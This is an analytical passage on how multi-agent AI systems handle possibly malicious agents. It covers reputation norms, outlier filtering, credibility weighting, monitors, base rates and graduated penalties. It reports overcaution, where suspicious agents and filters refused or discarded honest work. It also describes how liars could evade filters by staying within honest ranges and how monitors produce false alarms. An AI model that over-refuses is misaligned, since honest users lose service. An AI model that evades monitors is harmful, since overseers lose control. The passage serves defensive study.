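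When getting help is a coin toss, honest agents and defectors both get it half the time. Only honest agents use their own resources to help others, so defectors come out ahead. Conduct no longer affects how others treat an agent, so refusing to help bad agents no longer deters anyone.

Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues compared all four norms in a simulated network. They placed 400 agents on a ring, where each dealt only with its nearest neighbours. Some agents always helped, some never did, and some helped only those they considered good. After every 50 rounds, agents tended to copy neighbours that had earned more. Agents made the wrong move 1% of the time, and observers misjudged 1% of acts. In one version, a single observer judged each act and everyone adopted its verdict, even when it was mistaken. In the other, all agents judged for themselves.

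When agents shared verdicts, stern judging and simple standing led to almost full cooperation if help was valuable enough. Cooperation reached at most about 80% under image scoring and 60% under shunning. When agents judged for themselves, the maximum under shunning fell to about 20%. Under stern judging, cooperation fell to zero unless help was very valuable and each agent had few neighbours. Results under simple standing and image scoring changed little.

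Image scoring and simple standing both limit the damage when observers disagree about a recipient. Under image scoring, observers ignore who the recipient was, so they can disagree about a donor only if one of them misses or misjudges the act. Under simple standing, everyone who sees a donor help considers the donor good, so a disagreement about the recipient matters only when the donor refuses. But image scoring failed when each agent had many neighbours, even with shared verdicts, which makes it a poor fit for a platform where any agent can contact any other.

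Simple standing may also be less reliable than this simulation suggests. Both simple standing and stern judging are among the "leading eight", the norms that an exhaustive search found could sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same verdicts. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) tested all eight with private judgement. Any of 50 agents could meet any other, and each agent saw 90% of acts and misread 5% of those. Five of the norms, including simple standing and stern judging, never took hold, and only one of the eight was in use more than half the time. However, the error rate was five times higher than in the network simulation, and agents had no neighbourhoods in which cooperators could cluster.

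### Sharing verdicts

In theory, agents can solve the problem by sharing their verdicts as well as their observations. Uchida and Sasaki's result holds even if every agent sees every act, as long as each sometimes misjudges, so a public log of who refused whom isn't enough if each agent interprets it alone. If agents share a single verdict and never misjudge, the proportion with a good reputation is 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the chance that an attempt to help fails. If ε is 1%, about 99% of agents have a good reputation.

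Cooperation can also survive some misjudgement when agents share verdicts, as the network simulation showed for stern judging. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies which norms remain stable when verdicts are shared but sometimes wrong.

But a wrong verdict turns everybody against an agent at once. In these models, the agent can restore its reputation the next time it helps a good recipient. A platform that suspends agents with bad reputations would take away that chance.

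It is also unclear whether language models would use the information well. To recognise a justified refusal, an agent needs to know how its partner's earlier partners behaved, but the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did not cooperate more when they could also see this.

### Giving a reason, or not judging at all

If Birch had said that it was refusing because Oak had approved Elm's code without reading it, Cedar could have changed its opinion of Oak instead of condemning Birch. The formula for *d* suggests that if explanations settle half of observers' disagreements about a recipient before those observers judge the donor, disagreement levels off at about 4% of agents instead of 50%. Settling only a tenth of the disagreements would keep it to about 15%.

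That estimate assumes honest explanations, and none of the simulations let agents explain themselves. A defector can invent an excuse, which does further harm if it accuses somebody else. A reason therefore helps most if observers can check it, for example by following a link to the review that Oak approved. Schmid, Shati and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that people need an apology before they can forgive, since without one they can't tell whether a refusal was justified.

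Observers can also decline to judge cases they find unclear. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) propose a norm called Staying, under which a donor that deals with a bad recipient keeps its existing reputation. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* supports the same neutral treatment, as its title indicates.

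Staying makes it much easier for cooperation to get started among defectors. Suppose the recipient of help gains five times what the helper loses, 1% of attempts to help fail and 1% of verdicts are wrong. Under Staying, agents that help only those with a good reputation can then take over a population of defectors if they make up about 0.3% of it. Under the four norms in the table, they need to make up about 21%. This model assumes that all agents share the same verdicts. When Schmid, Shati and colleagues simulated agents that judge privately, a leading eight norm that works almost exactly like Staying was in use only 24% of the time.

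### Forgiveness in groups

Forgiveness works well between two agents but helps much less in groups whose members judge each other by reputation. Schmid, Shati and colleagues tested two forms of forgiveness. An agent could forgive in judgement by occasionally rating a donor good when the norm called for a bad rating, or forgive in action by occasionally helping an agent it still considered bad.

In one test, a third of the agents followed one of the "leading eight" norms, a third always helped, and a third never did. Observers misread 5% of acts.

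| | No forgiveness | Forgiving 5% of bad ratings | Helping 5% of the time instead of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-followers that consider one another bad | 11.6% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Defectors that norm-followers consider good | 7.5% | 13.9% | 7.4% |

Forgiving in judgement made both kinds of mistake more common. It happens in private, so if Elm forgives Oak and then helps it, observers that still consider Oak bad may condemn Elm. Helping is visible to others, but it also benefits defectors.

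When agents could switch to more profitable behaviour, defectors made up 65.8% of the population without forgiveness, 78.6% when agents forgave in judgement and 67.0% when they forgave in action. Of the eight norms, only the one resembling Staying gained from forgiveness, growing from 24.3% to 27.4% of the population, and only when agents forgave in action. Agents that judge by reputation should therefore correct wrong ratings openly, so that other observers can follow, instead of each forgiving offenders at random.

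### Requiring more than one offence

The most promising remedy for private judgement is to base an agent's reputation on more than one act. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which each agent keeps a score for every other agent, in one version from −5 to 5. The agent adds a point for each act it judges good, subtracts one for each act it judges bad, and treats scores of zero or more as good. If Cedar's score for Birch is 5, the refusal that Cedar misunderstands lowers it to 4. Cedar continues to help Birch, so Elm has no reason to condemn Cedar.

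With scores like these, four of the leading eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts. Groups also recovered from a single disagreement more often and in fewer steps than when agents rated each other only as good or bad.

An agent can exploit this patience. With a score of 5, it can refuse to help six times before its score falls below zero. It can also alternate between helping and refusing, which keeps its score steady indefinitely. The competitors in these simulations either always helped or never did, so the results don't show how well the norms withstand a more calculating opponent.

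The same weakness appears between two agents. An agent playing tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. This strategy beat plain tit-for-tat in a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of going wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation, and averages 4 points per round while the tit-for-two-tats agent averages 1.5.

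Agents can reduce the risk of mistaken refusals by tolerating more offences when each one does less harm. A missing code review usually does little harm and could easily be an accident, so it makes sense to wait for several before refusing to deal with the agent responsible. A message that tries to extract a password can do all its damage the first time, so a single attempt may be enough reason to refuse.

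## What is lost when agents discard suspicious messages?

Refusing a code review withholds only an agent's own work, but discarding a message also loses whatever the message contained. This loss is easiest to see when the messages are just numbers.

Suppose several delivery agents need to agree on how many minutes a trip will take. Each starts with its own estimate and exchanges estimates with its neighbours, meaning the agents it can communicate with directly. Up to *F* of an agent's neighbours may be lying, and the agent doesn't know which. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, analyse a rule for this problem called W-MSR (short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). In each round, every honest agent does the following:

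1. It ranks the values it received from its neighbours.
2. It discards the *F* highest values above its own, or all of those above its own if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with the remaining ones and adopts the result.

Suppose an agent estimates 10 minutes, its neighbours report 2, 9, 11 and 50, and *F* = 1. The agent discards 2 and 50 and averages 9, 10 and 11, so its estimate stays at 10. A plain average of all five numbers would have been 16.4. Discarding the 50 prevents a bad estimate if that report was a lie, but it throws away the one correct report if the 50 came from the only agent that knows a bridge is closed.

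Zhang and Sundaram prove that if the honest agents reach agreement, they agree on a value between their lowest and highest starting values. A lie above every honest value is always among the *F* highest values an agent receives, so every honest agent discards it, and likewise discards any lie below every honest value. Liars can still shift the result within the honest range. The guarantee is therefore very useful when honest agents measure the same thing with small errors, like thermometers in one room. It is much less useful when one honest agent reports 50 and the others report about 10, because any answer from about 10 to 50 satisfies it.

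### Honest agents that never agree

The rule can also prevent agreement when nobody is lying. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) prove this with a simple network in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*. For example, 100 honest agents are split into two groups of 50, and each agent can communicate with everyone in its own group and exactly one partner in the other. If one group starts at 10, the other starts at 50, and all the agents use W-MSR with *F* = 1, the two groups never reach agreement.

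An agent in the first group receives 49 tens and a single 50. Only the 50 is above its own value, so the agent discards it, averages the tens and stays at 10. Its partner in the second group discards the single 10 for the same reason and stays at 50. Each agent has discarded the only value it received from the other group, so the next round begins with the same values and the two groups never agree.

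This network is densely connected by the usual measure, since splitting it would require removing 50 agents. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) describes the classic condition for getting information past *F* liars: any two agents must have at least 2*F* + 1 separate paths between them. Here they have 50, enough to withstand 24 liars that each tell all their neighbours the same thing. But the methods that achieve this require every agent to know the layout of the whole network. Agents that know only their own neighbours and discard outliers can fail here even when there are no liars.

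W-MSR needs the network to have a property called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. The network above is only 1-robust, because no agent in either half has more than one neighbour in the other. Zhang and Sundaram show that W-MSR always leads to agreement if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust, which means 3-robust for *F* = 1.

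This follows from comparing the honest agents that currently have the highest value with those that have the lowest. At least one agent in these two groups has 2*F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. At most *F* of those neighbours are liars, so at least *F* + 1 are honest, and their values are either all above or all below the agent's own. The agent discards at most *F* values on that side, so at least one honest value remains and moves the agent's value towards the others.

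Less robust networks may not reach agreement. Some 2*F*-robust networks fail if the liars are in certain positions, and any network that is not at least (*F* + 1)-robust can stall as the 100 agents did.

How often this matters depends on which agents talk to each other. In networks whose links form at random, robustness appears at about the same density of links as ordinary connectivity, so the 100-agent network is an unusual case. But two companies whose agents talk mainly to their colleagues resemble it more than they resemble a random network. Checking whether a large existing network is robust enough is computationally very hard. Building robustness in from the start is easier, because an *r*-robust network stays *r*-robust if each new agent connects to at least *r* existing ones.

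Trimming extreme values also helps language models agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents running a small Llama model try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. In one test, software removed the six highest and six lowest values before the agents saw the rest. With this filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten trials, both with four liars and with none. Without it, they agreed in two of ten trials with four liars and six of ten with none.

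In the trials without liars, all 12 values that the software removed in each round were honest, yet removing them did no harm because the test measured only agreement. The agents started with random numbers, none more correct than any other, so discarding an honest report lost no useful information. In the trials with liars, the liars had instructions to push towards the extremes, where the filter was bound to catch them. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar could get past the filter by staying within the honest range.

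### When one agent knows something the others don't

In most teamwork, some answers are better than others, and the evidence for the best one may be spread among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails.

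North Hill is the right choice, though it looks like the worst. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts count against the bridge and the tunnel, while North Hill still has a driveway.

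The agent that warns about the dam looks to the other three much like a saboteur that has invented a dam, because both make a claim that nobody else can confirm and both argue against the option that the shared facts favour. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, point out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it has seen something the others have not. A filter that treats disagreement as a sign of dishonesty will tend to remove the agents whose information the team most needs.

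Teams are bad at using information that only one member has, even when no messages are filtered out. Across 15 models, Li and colleagues found that teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time when the evidence was divided among their members, while a single agent with all the evidence was right 80.7% of the time. The agents kept discussing what everybody already knew and rarely asked what others might have seen. Human groups also had difficulty with three of the problems, answering correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of many earlier studies in which human groups also spent much more time on shared information than on what only one member knew.

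Brito and Baquero adapted the 65 problems for teams in which specialists each held part of the evidence and a coordinator gave the final answer. All of these agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One specialist in each team was told to argue for a particular wrong answer. A verifier read a short statement from each specialist and decided whether to reject it. The coordinator worked from the specialists' stored model states, which contained the evidence they had read. When the verifier rejected a statement, that specialist's state was removed too.

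| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Statements from malicious specialists | 33 | 32 |
| Statements from honest specialists | 89 | 99 |

The verifier caught about half of the liars but also rejected almost half of the honest specialists. It rejected 122 of the 253 statements in all. Rejecting 122 at random would have caught about 31 liars, only two fewer than the verifier caught.

With the filter in place, exact-match accuracy fell from 0.231 to 0.200, or from 15 correct answers to 13. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that filtering made the teams worse. The number of honest specialists the filter rejected is stronger evidence. If the verifier independently rejects each of a team's three honest specialists with a 47% probability, all three get through only about 15% of the time.

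A more accurate filter would have helped. When Brito and Baquero removed only one specialist from each team, the teams got 22 answers right, as many as in a run with no liar and no filter. This suggests that a team can do well without one member's evidence if that removes the liar, but not if it also loses the evidence of several honest members.

Even when every specialist was honest, the filter removed nearly half of what they sent, reduced correct answers from 22 to 20, and nearly doubled the estimated time per question. A better team might lose more, because Qwen3-4B did not use the evidence well. It got only 18 answers right when one agent had all of it. But a stronger verifier would probably reject fewer honest specialists.

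Telling agents to be more suspicious is unlikely to solve this, because the wary agents in the simulated chemistry laboratory refused many harmless requests. *BASIS* (2026) describes a more promising instruction for HiddenBench teams. It tells each agent to consider what the others may know or lack, separate observation from interpretation, and not treat disagreement as deception. In the evacuation problem, an agent following this instruction would ask how its colleague knows about the dam before deciding whether to believe it. Li and colleagues found that a simple structure for exchanging information during the discussion also improved results substantially.

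Discarding is much safer when all agents have the same information and can check one another's answers. One example is the scoring scheme of Lee and colleagues, in which each agent drops up to *F* of the answers it considers worse than its own. In one test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on competition mathematics problems. They started with every answer right and ended with 93% right. When agents instead trusted the confidence each sender claimed, the honest agents fell to 10%. But the scheme depends on the receiver's judgement, so an agent that is confidently wrong will give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its mistake.

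### Giving an agent less weight

Instead of discarding a doubtful message, a team can let it count for less. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score that starts at, for example, 0.5. After the team answers a question, a judge rates the answer with a reward *r* between −1 and 1. The judge also estimates each agent's contribution *C* to the answer. An agent's new score is

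old score × (1 + η*Cr*),

where η sets how fast scores change. An agent that contributed a lot to a bad answer loses the most credibility, and one that contributed a lot to a good answer gains the most. When a coordinator combines the agents' next answers, it can see their scores.

Suppose three adversaries each contribute 30% of a wrong answer and two honest agents contribute 5% each. With η = 0.4 and *r* = −1, each adversary's score falls from 0.5 to 0.44 and each honest agent's falls to 0.49. After ten such answers, the scores are about 0.14 and 0.41. The two honest agents then outweigh the three adversaries, with a combined weight of 0.82 compared to 0.42.

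Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams with this make-up, using small models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, credibility scores raised the accuracy of a team running Llama 3.2 from 23% to 42% (43% in one of the paper's tables). Teams running Qwen2.5 improved from 65% to 75.5%. In the Llama team, the scores also determined the order in which agents talked to one another, so weighting by credibility may not account for the whole gain. On open-ended research questions, a team running Mistral did 7 points worse with the scores than without them.

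The baseline was a coordinator that saw the same answers without credibility scores. On GSM8K, a simple majority vote did better than credibility scores, even though three of the five agents were adversaries. The adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, which suggests they were not very persistent.

Credibility scores also require reliable feedback after each answer. The judge in most of these tests was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the agents. When Llama 3.2 did the judging instead, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini was not good enough at judging code. On 50 programming problems, a single agent got 32% right before any discussion, while a team using the scores got at most 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues ask whether a team that needs a stronger judge should simply give the judge the task.

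In a shared environment, agents often get no feedback on the messages that matter most, such as the lunch offers that the purchasing agent turned down. Similarly, under the update formula, if the coordinator gives an agent so little weight that its contribution *C* is zero, the agent's score stays the same however good its messages are. An honest agent that had bad luck early on may therefore never recover unless the team occasionally tries its advice.

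Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, tested similar scores based on past performance, though not this system. Ten agents answered the same questions, and in some runs three of them were malicious. On competition mathematics with no attack, none of the five existing scoring methods did better than giving every agent an equal vote, which got 59.25% right. Under attack, the best of these methods scored agents on their past successes and failures and averaged 54.37%.

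The researchers' own system also examines each new answer before deciding how much weight to give it. It got 66.75% right without an attack and 61.95% under attack. However, this precaution slightly lowered the score on programming problems with no attack, where the system scored 77.75% and equal voting scored 79.50%.

Those tests are weak evidence about teams like the one planning the evacuation, because all ten agents had the same information. The system rates an answer partly by how well it agrees with the other answers. This makes sense for a mathematics problem that every agent can see, but it would lower the weight of the one agent that knows about the dam. Down-weighting still has an advantage over filtering in such a team, because the coordinator receives the warning and can investigate it.

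### When ignoring messages justifies itself

So far we have assumed that senders behave the same way whether or not anyone listens, but in practice being ignored can change what they send. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, but their interests differ slightly. The sender can make any claim without penalty, and the receiver can't check it before acting.

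Suppose a supplier's agent knows how much storage a customer's project will need, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 terabyte. The customer's agent decides how much to rent and wants to match the need exactly. The supplier wants it to rent 0.1 terabytes more than the project needs. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount rented and the amount that side wants.

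The supplier would exaggerate exact figures if the customer believed them, so they are not credible, but a rougher message can be. Suppose the supplier says only "low" if the need is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The customer then rents the average need for the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. When the need is exactly 0.3, the supplier wants the customer to rent 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. The supplier therefore prefers to say "low" when the need is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

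Now suppose the customer ignores all messages and always rents 0.5. The supplier gains nothing by being informative, so it may as well send the same message whatever the need is. The messages are then worthless, and the customer is right to ignore them. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

Both agents do worse when the customer ignores the supplier's rough messages. The customer's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, when it ignores the supplier, and 0.031 when it listens. Listening also reduces the supplier's average loss by the same amount. If the supplier wanted an extra 0.25 terabytes or more, no message could be credible, and ignoring it would be the only stable outcome. But babbling is possible at every level of conflict, even if the two agents want exactly the same thing. Finding only noise in a channel therefore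 doesn't prove that its users had nothing useful to tell each other.

The model leaves out some things that help honest agents. Many of them tell the truth without calculating whether it benefits them, and a claim the receiver can check doesn't depend on trust. But the model also leaves out the effort of writing a message, which can make the problem worse.

Suppose an honest seller spends 5 cents on each offer, earns $5 from a reply, and gets a reply from a third of the receivers who read the offer. If receivers discard strangers' messages at random, the seller breaks even when they read 3% of the messages. A spammer that pays a tenth of a cent per message, earns $2 per reply and gets a reply from one reader in 500 breaks even only when they read 25%. Discarding most messages therefore works well up to a point, because the spammer gives up long before the seller. But if receivers read less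 than 3%, the seller gives up too. The remaining messages then come from senders with almost no costs, such as the operators of the Storm botnet, and an agent that looks at its inbox will conclude that it was right to ignore everyone.

An agent can avoid this outcome by reading a random sample of the messages it would otherwise discard and answering the good ones. In this example, reading 5% is enough to keep the honest seller in business but not the spammer. A separate agent with no tools and no access to private information should read the sample, in case a message contains a prompt injection.

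The agent can also use the sample to estimate how many honest messages the filter is rejecting, which it needs to know before deciding how strict to make the filter. If a filter rejects 1,000 messages and 10 of a random 50 are honest, it has probably rejected between 100 and 330 honest messages.

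## How sure should an agent be before it stops responding?

How strict a filter should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that replying to an honest agent is worth *b* on average, replying to a bad one costs *h*, and ignoring either gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that the sender is acting in bad faith, a reply is worth

(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*

on average. This is negative, and the agent should withhold its reply, when

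*p* > *b*/(*b* + *h*).

If *b* is $2 and *h* is $18, the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. The purchasing agent is in this position if an unknown seller offers $2 off an $18 lunch but wants payment in advance. It should refuse if more than one such seller in ten is a fraud, even if most are honest. If *b* and *h* are equal, the threshold is 50%. A stranger's request to swap code reviews is closer to this case, because a wasted review does about as much harm as a useful one does good. Replying to ordinary spam costs so little that the threshold is higher still. If a reply costs two cents and an honest sender's business is worth $2, the agent should keep replying until it is 99% sure the sender is a spammer.

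The threshold depends on the action as well as the sender, so the purchasing agent can ask a seller it doubts about outdoor seating and still refuse to pay in advance. If the two may meet again, *b* should also include the value of the later dealings that a mistaken refusal puts at risk. The agent will rarely know the gain or the possible loss exactly. If the possible loss is between $6 and $54, the threshold for a $2 gain is anywhere from 25% down to 4%.

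### What one flag is worth

An agent can estimate *p* by starting with the base rate, the share of all messages that are bad, and adjusting it when a monitor flags a message. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) tested monitors that read a shared channel and report suspicious messages to a coordinator, which can quarantine the sender. The most accurate monitor, which used the small open model Gemma 4 12B, caught 419 of 500 attacks (83.8%) and flagged 57 of 500 harmless messages (11.4%).

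In that test, 88% of the flagged messages were attacks, but half of all the messages were attacks. The next table applies the same two rates to 10,000 messages at other base rates. Researchers have classed about 18% of posts on Moltbook as harmful.

| Share of messages that are bad | Bad messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 1,129 | 7% |
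| 18% | 1,508 | 935 | 62% |
| 50% | 4,190 | 570 | 88% |

If 1% of messages are bad, a flagged message has a 7% chance of being bad. That is below even the 10% threshold, so the agent should still answer it. If 18% are bad, a stranger's message is above the 10% threshold before the monitor checks it. The monitor is then useful mainly for clearing messages, since one it doesn't flag has only a 4% chance of being bad.

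The base rate can change which monitor is better. Gosmar and Dahl also tested Qwen3 8B, which caught only 43.4% of attacks but flagged only 2.2% of harmless messages. The table below shows the total cost of mistakes per 1,000 messages, assuming that ignoring an honest message costs $2 and answering a bad one costs $18.

| Policy | 1% of messages are bad | 18% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | $180 | $3,240 |
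| Answer nothing | $1,980 | $1,640 |
| Ignore what Gemma flags | $255 | $712 |
| Ignore what Qwen3 flags | $145 | $1,870 |

When bad messages are rare, acting on Gemma's verdicts costs more than having no monitor, while acting on Qwen3's saves money. When bad messages are common, Gemma is much better than Qwen3, which lets through so many attacks that the agent would do better to answer nobody.

These calculations assume that both monitors would do as well on real traffic as in the test, which is doubtful. Another model, Grok 4.7, wrote all 1,000 messages for an imaginary travel-planning team, and nearly all of them were single messages outside any conversation. Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the harmless half difficult by including quotations of attacks and authorised exports of data, so 11.4% is probably too high for ordinary traffic. The 83.8% may also be too high, because a model may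 recognise another model's attacks more easily than a person's. Gemma caught all of the easy attacks but only 69% of the hard ones. In addition, a fifth of the "attacks" were false statements, unsupported statements or prompts designed to elicit them, and many messages like these would come from agents that are faulty rather than malicious.

Most tests of this kind have a similar problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors rated an attack as more suspicious than an honest session 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. At the same 2% rate, 11.7% of its alerts would be correct if all the honest sessions were ordinary,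 but only 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

Detectors trained on one collection of agent sessions did no better than chance on another. An operator that relies on published accuracy figures may therefore set its threshold badly. It would learn more by checking a random sample of its own traffic by hand.

### When several flags count as one

A second flag can settle a case that the first left open. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a sender is bad divided by the probability that it is honest. Gemma flags 83.8% of attacks and 11.4% of harmless messages, so each flag multiplies the odds by 0.838/0.114, or about 7.4. This is what happens to a sender that starts with a 1% chance of being bad:

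| Independent flags | Odds | Probability that the sender is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 80% |

Two flags are enough to pass the 10% threshold, and three to pass the 50% one. A clean result multiplies the odds by 0.18, so one flag and one clean result leave the odds almost unchanged.

This works only if the flags are independent, meaning that an honest message that has drawn one flag is no more likely than any other honest message to draw a second (and likewise for bad messages). Flags from repeated runs of the same monitor are not independent. When Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma again on all 1,000 messages, it gave exactly the same verdicts, so three flags from three runs would leave the probability at 7%.

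Waiting for the sender's next message may not help much either, because it may look suspicious for the same reason as the first. For example, an honest agent that writes security reports will quote attacks in all of them. In a separate test with longer conversations, a check for repeated probing flagged all 25 conversations in which an honest agent had a legitimate reason to repeat its questions.

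A different monitor can make the same mistakes. Gosmar and Dahl also used four simple rules that search for suspicious phrases. If the rules and Gemma had been independent, a flag from the rules would have multiplied the odds that a message was an attack by 2.6. But among the messages Gemma flagged, the rules flagged 31% of the attacks and 40% of the harmless messages. So once Gemma had flagged a message, a flag from the rules was slight evidence that it was harmless. This is partly because many of the harmless messages in the test were deliberately written to contain those phrases.

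Changing the model inside a monitor helps less than one might expect. Abbasi and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same monitoring instructions, and the agreement between their flags scored 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two monitors that are usually right will agree fairly often even if their mistakes are independent, but at these error rates, independent mistakes would have produced a score of about 0.5 at most.

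Suppose a second monitor flags 95% of the bad messages that the first one flagged and half of the honest ones. Its flag multiplies the odds by only 1.9, which raises the probability from 7% to 12% instead of 35%. A different kind of evidence is more likely to be independent. For example, the purchasing agent could check whether the restaurant's own website lists the same menu, or whether the payment account is in the restaurant's name.

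Blocking a sender on its first flag causes a further problem, because a monitor has many chances to wrongly flag an active agent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector for agents that leak information after someone recruits them. Among agents that refused to leak, it flagged only about 5% of actions, but 59% of sessions contained at least one flag. Halting agents at their first flag would therefore have stopped most of these innocent sessions, so halting an agent needs a stricter standard than sending one action for review.

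### Between answering and excluding

The threshold of *b*/(*b* + *h*) assumes that an agent can only reply or ignore. Often it can take a less disruptive step first. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of requiring a callback before a large transfer, where more false alarms can be acceptable than when blocking routine calls.

Suppose the purchasing agent can ask a seller a test question for ten cents. An honest seller passes 95% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time, and the agent deals only with sellers that pass. With *b* = $2 and *h* = $18, dealing with the seller straight away is worth 2 − 20*p* dollars on average. Asking first is worth

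0.95 × 2(1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 18*p* − 0.1 = 1.8 − 5.5*p*.

The agent should therefore deal straight away if *p* is below 1.4%, ask the question if *p* is between 1.4% and 33%, and ignore the seller if *p* is above 33%. If *b* and *h* are both $2, the range for asking is 12% to 78%. For the seller with one flag and a 7% chance of being dishonest, the agent should ask the question in the first case and deal straight away in the second.

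A test is useless if bad agents pass as easily as honest ones. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) uses questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give each agent's opinion, without cutting any agent off. A manipulator that recognises these questions can answer them correctly and lie about everything else, so the questions need to look like ordinary work.

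A small trial transaction limits the loss. If the agent needs ten lunches, ordering one first puts $18 at risk instead of $180, though it won't expose a seller that waits for the large order before cheating. Waiting risks less than a trial but helps only if new information arrives in the meantime, such as other buyers' complaints.

When an agent blocks someone, an expiry date limits the damage if the block was a mistake. If an honest seller's offers are worth $2 a week to a buyer, a two-week block costs the buyer $4, while a permanent one costs $104 in the first year. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a milder first step, in which a suspected agent can still operate but only with a limited set of partners.

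An appeal can correct mistakes sooner. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting an agent's state. Under it, a monitor can mark an agent as "under review", but a separate coordinator compares the alert with other evidence, then either quarantines the agent or returns it to normal. This separation matters because a monitor that hears appeals against its own flags may repeat those flags, as Gemma did.

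### Do graduated penalties work?

The best-known case for starting gently comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who compared fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources that had lasted with ones that had failed. In those that lasted, penalties typically started very low and became stronger if a user kept breaking the rules. Ostrom and colleagues found no group that punished one violation with permanent refusal. Graduated penalties are one item on Ostrom's list of features that successful systems share, which also includes monitoring and clear boundaries. In a later review of more than 100 studies, two thirds confirmed that successful systems had most of the listed features, which supports the list as a whole more than it supports graduated penalties alone.

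A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of penalties. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) compared graduated and strict penalties among people sharing a resource, and found that graduated ones were more effective in the long term. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) explains this advantage by the fact that monitors make mistakes. A light first penalty acts as a warning, so it does little harm if it is mistaken and gives a real offender a chance to change.

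However, this protects honest agents only from occasional errors. The security agent that quotes attacks in every report would be flagged each time and go from a warning to a ban, just as a real attacker would. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) suggests letting an agent's count of offences fall over time, but that doesn't help an agent that is flagged faster than its flags expire. A system with escalating penalties therefore needs to let agents appeal before it imposes the severe ones.

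It is also uncertain whether warnings and small penalties deter language-model agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and agents in a public goods game where players can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, while the agents' contributions fell slightly.

One reason may be that many agents keep no record between sessions. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) points out that such an agent may not know it has been penalized, so the platform's software has to enforce the penalty instead of relying on the agent to learn from it. Johnson proposes a sequence of warning, rate limit, suspension and ban, with a separate quarantine for agents that are merely broken. A simulation of the whole system never triggered any of these penalties, so they remain untested.

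A warning can still work if the agent sees it when it matters. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a server that displayed a notice denying access to AI agents. Agents running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stopped when they saw it, even if their instructions said that the server's owner had given permission. Such a notice requires almost no resources and no memory, but it stops only agents willing to obey it.

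### Graded and immediate exclusion of agents

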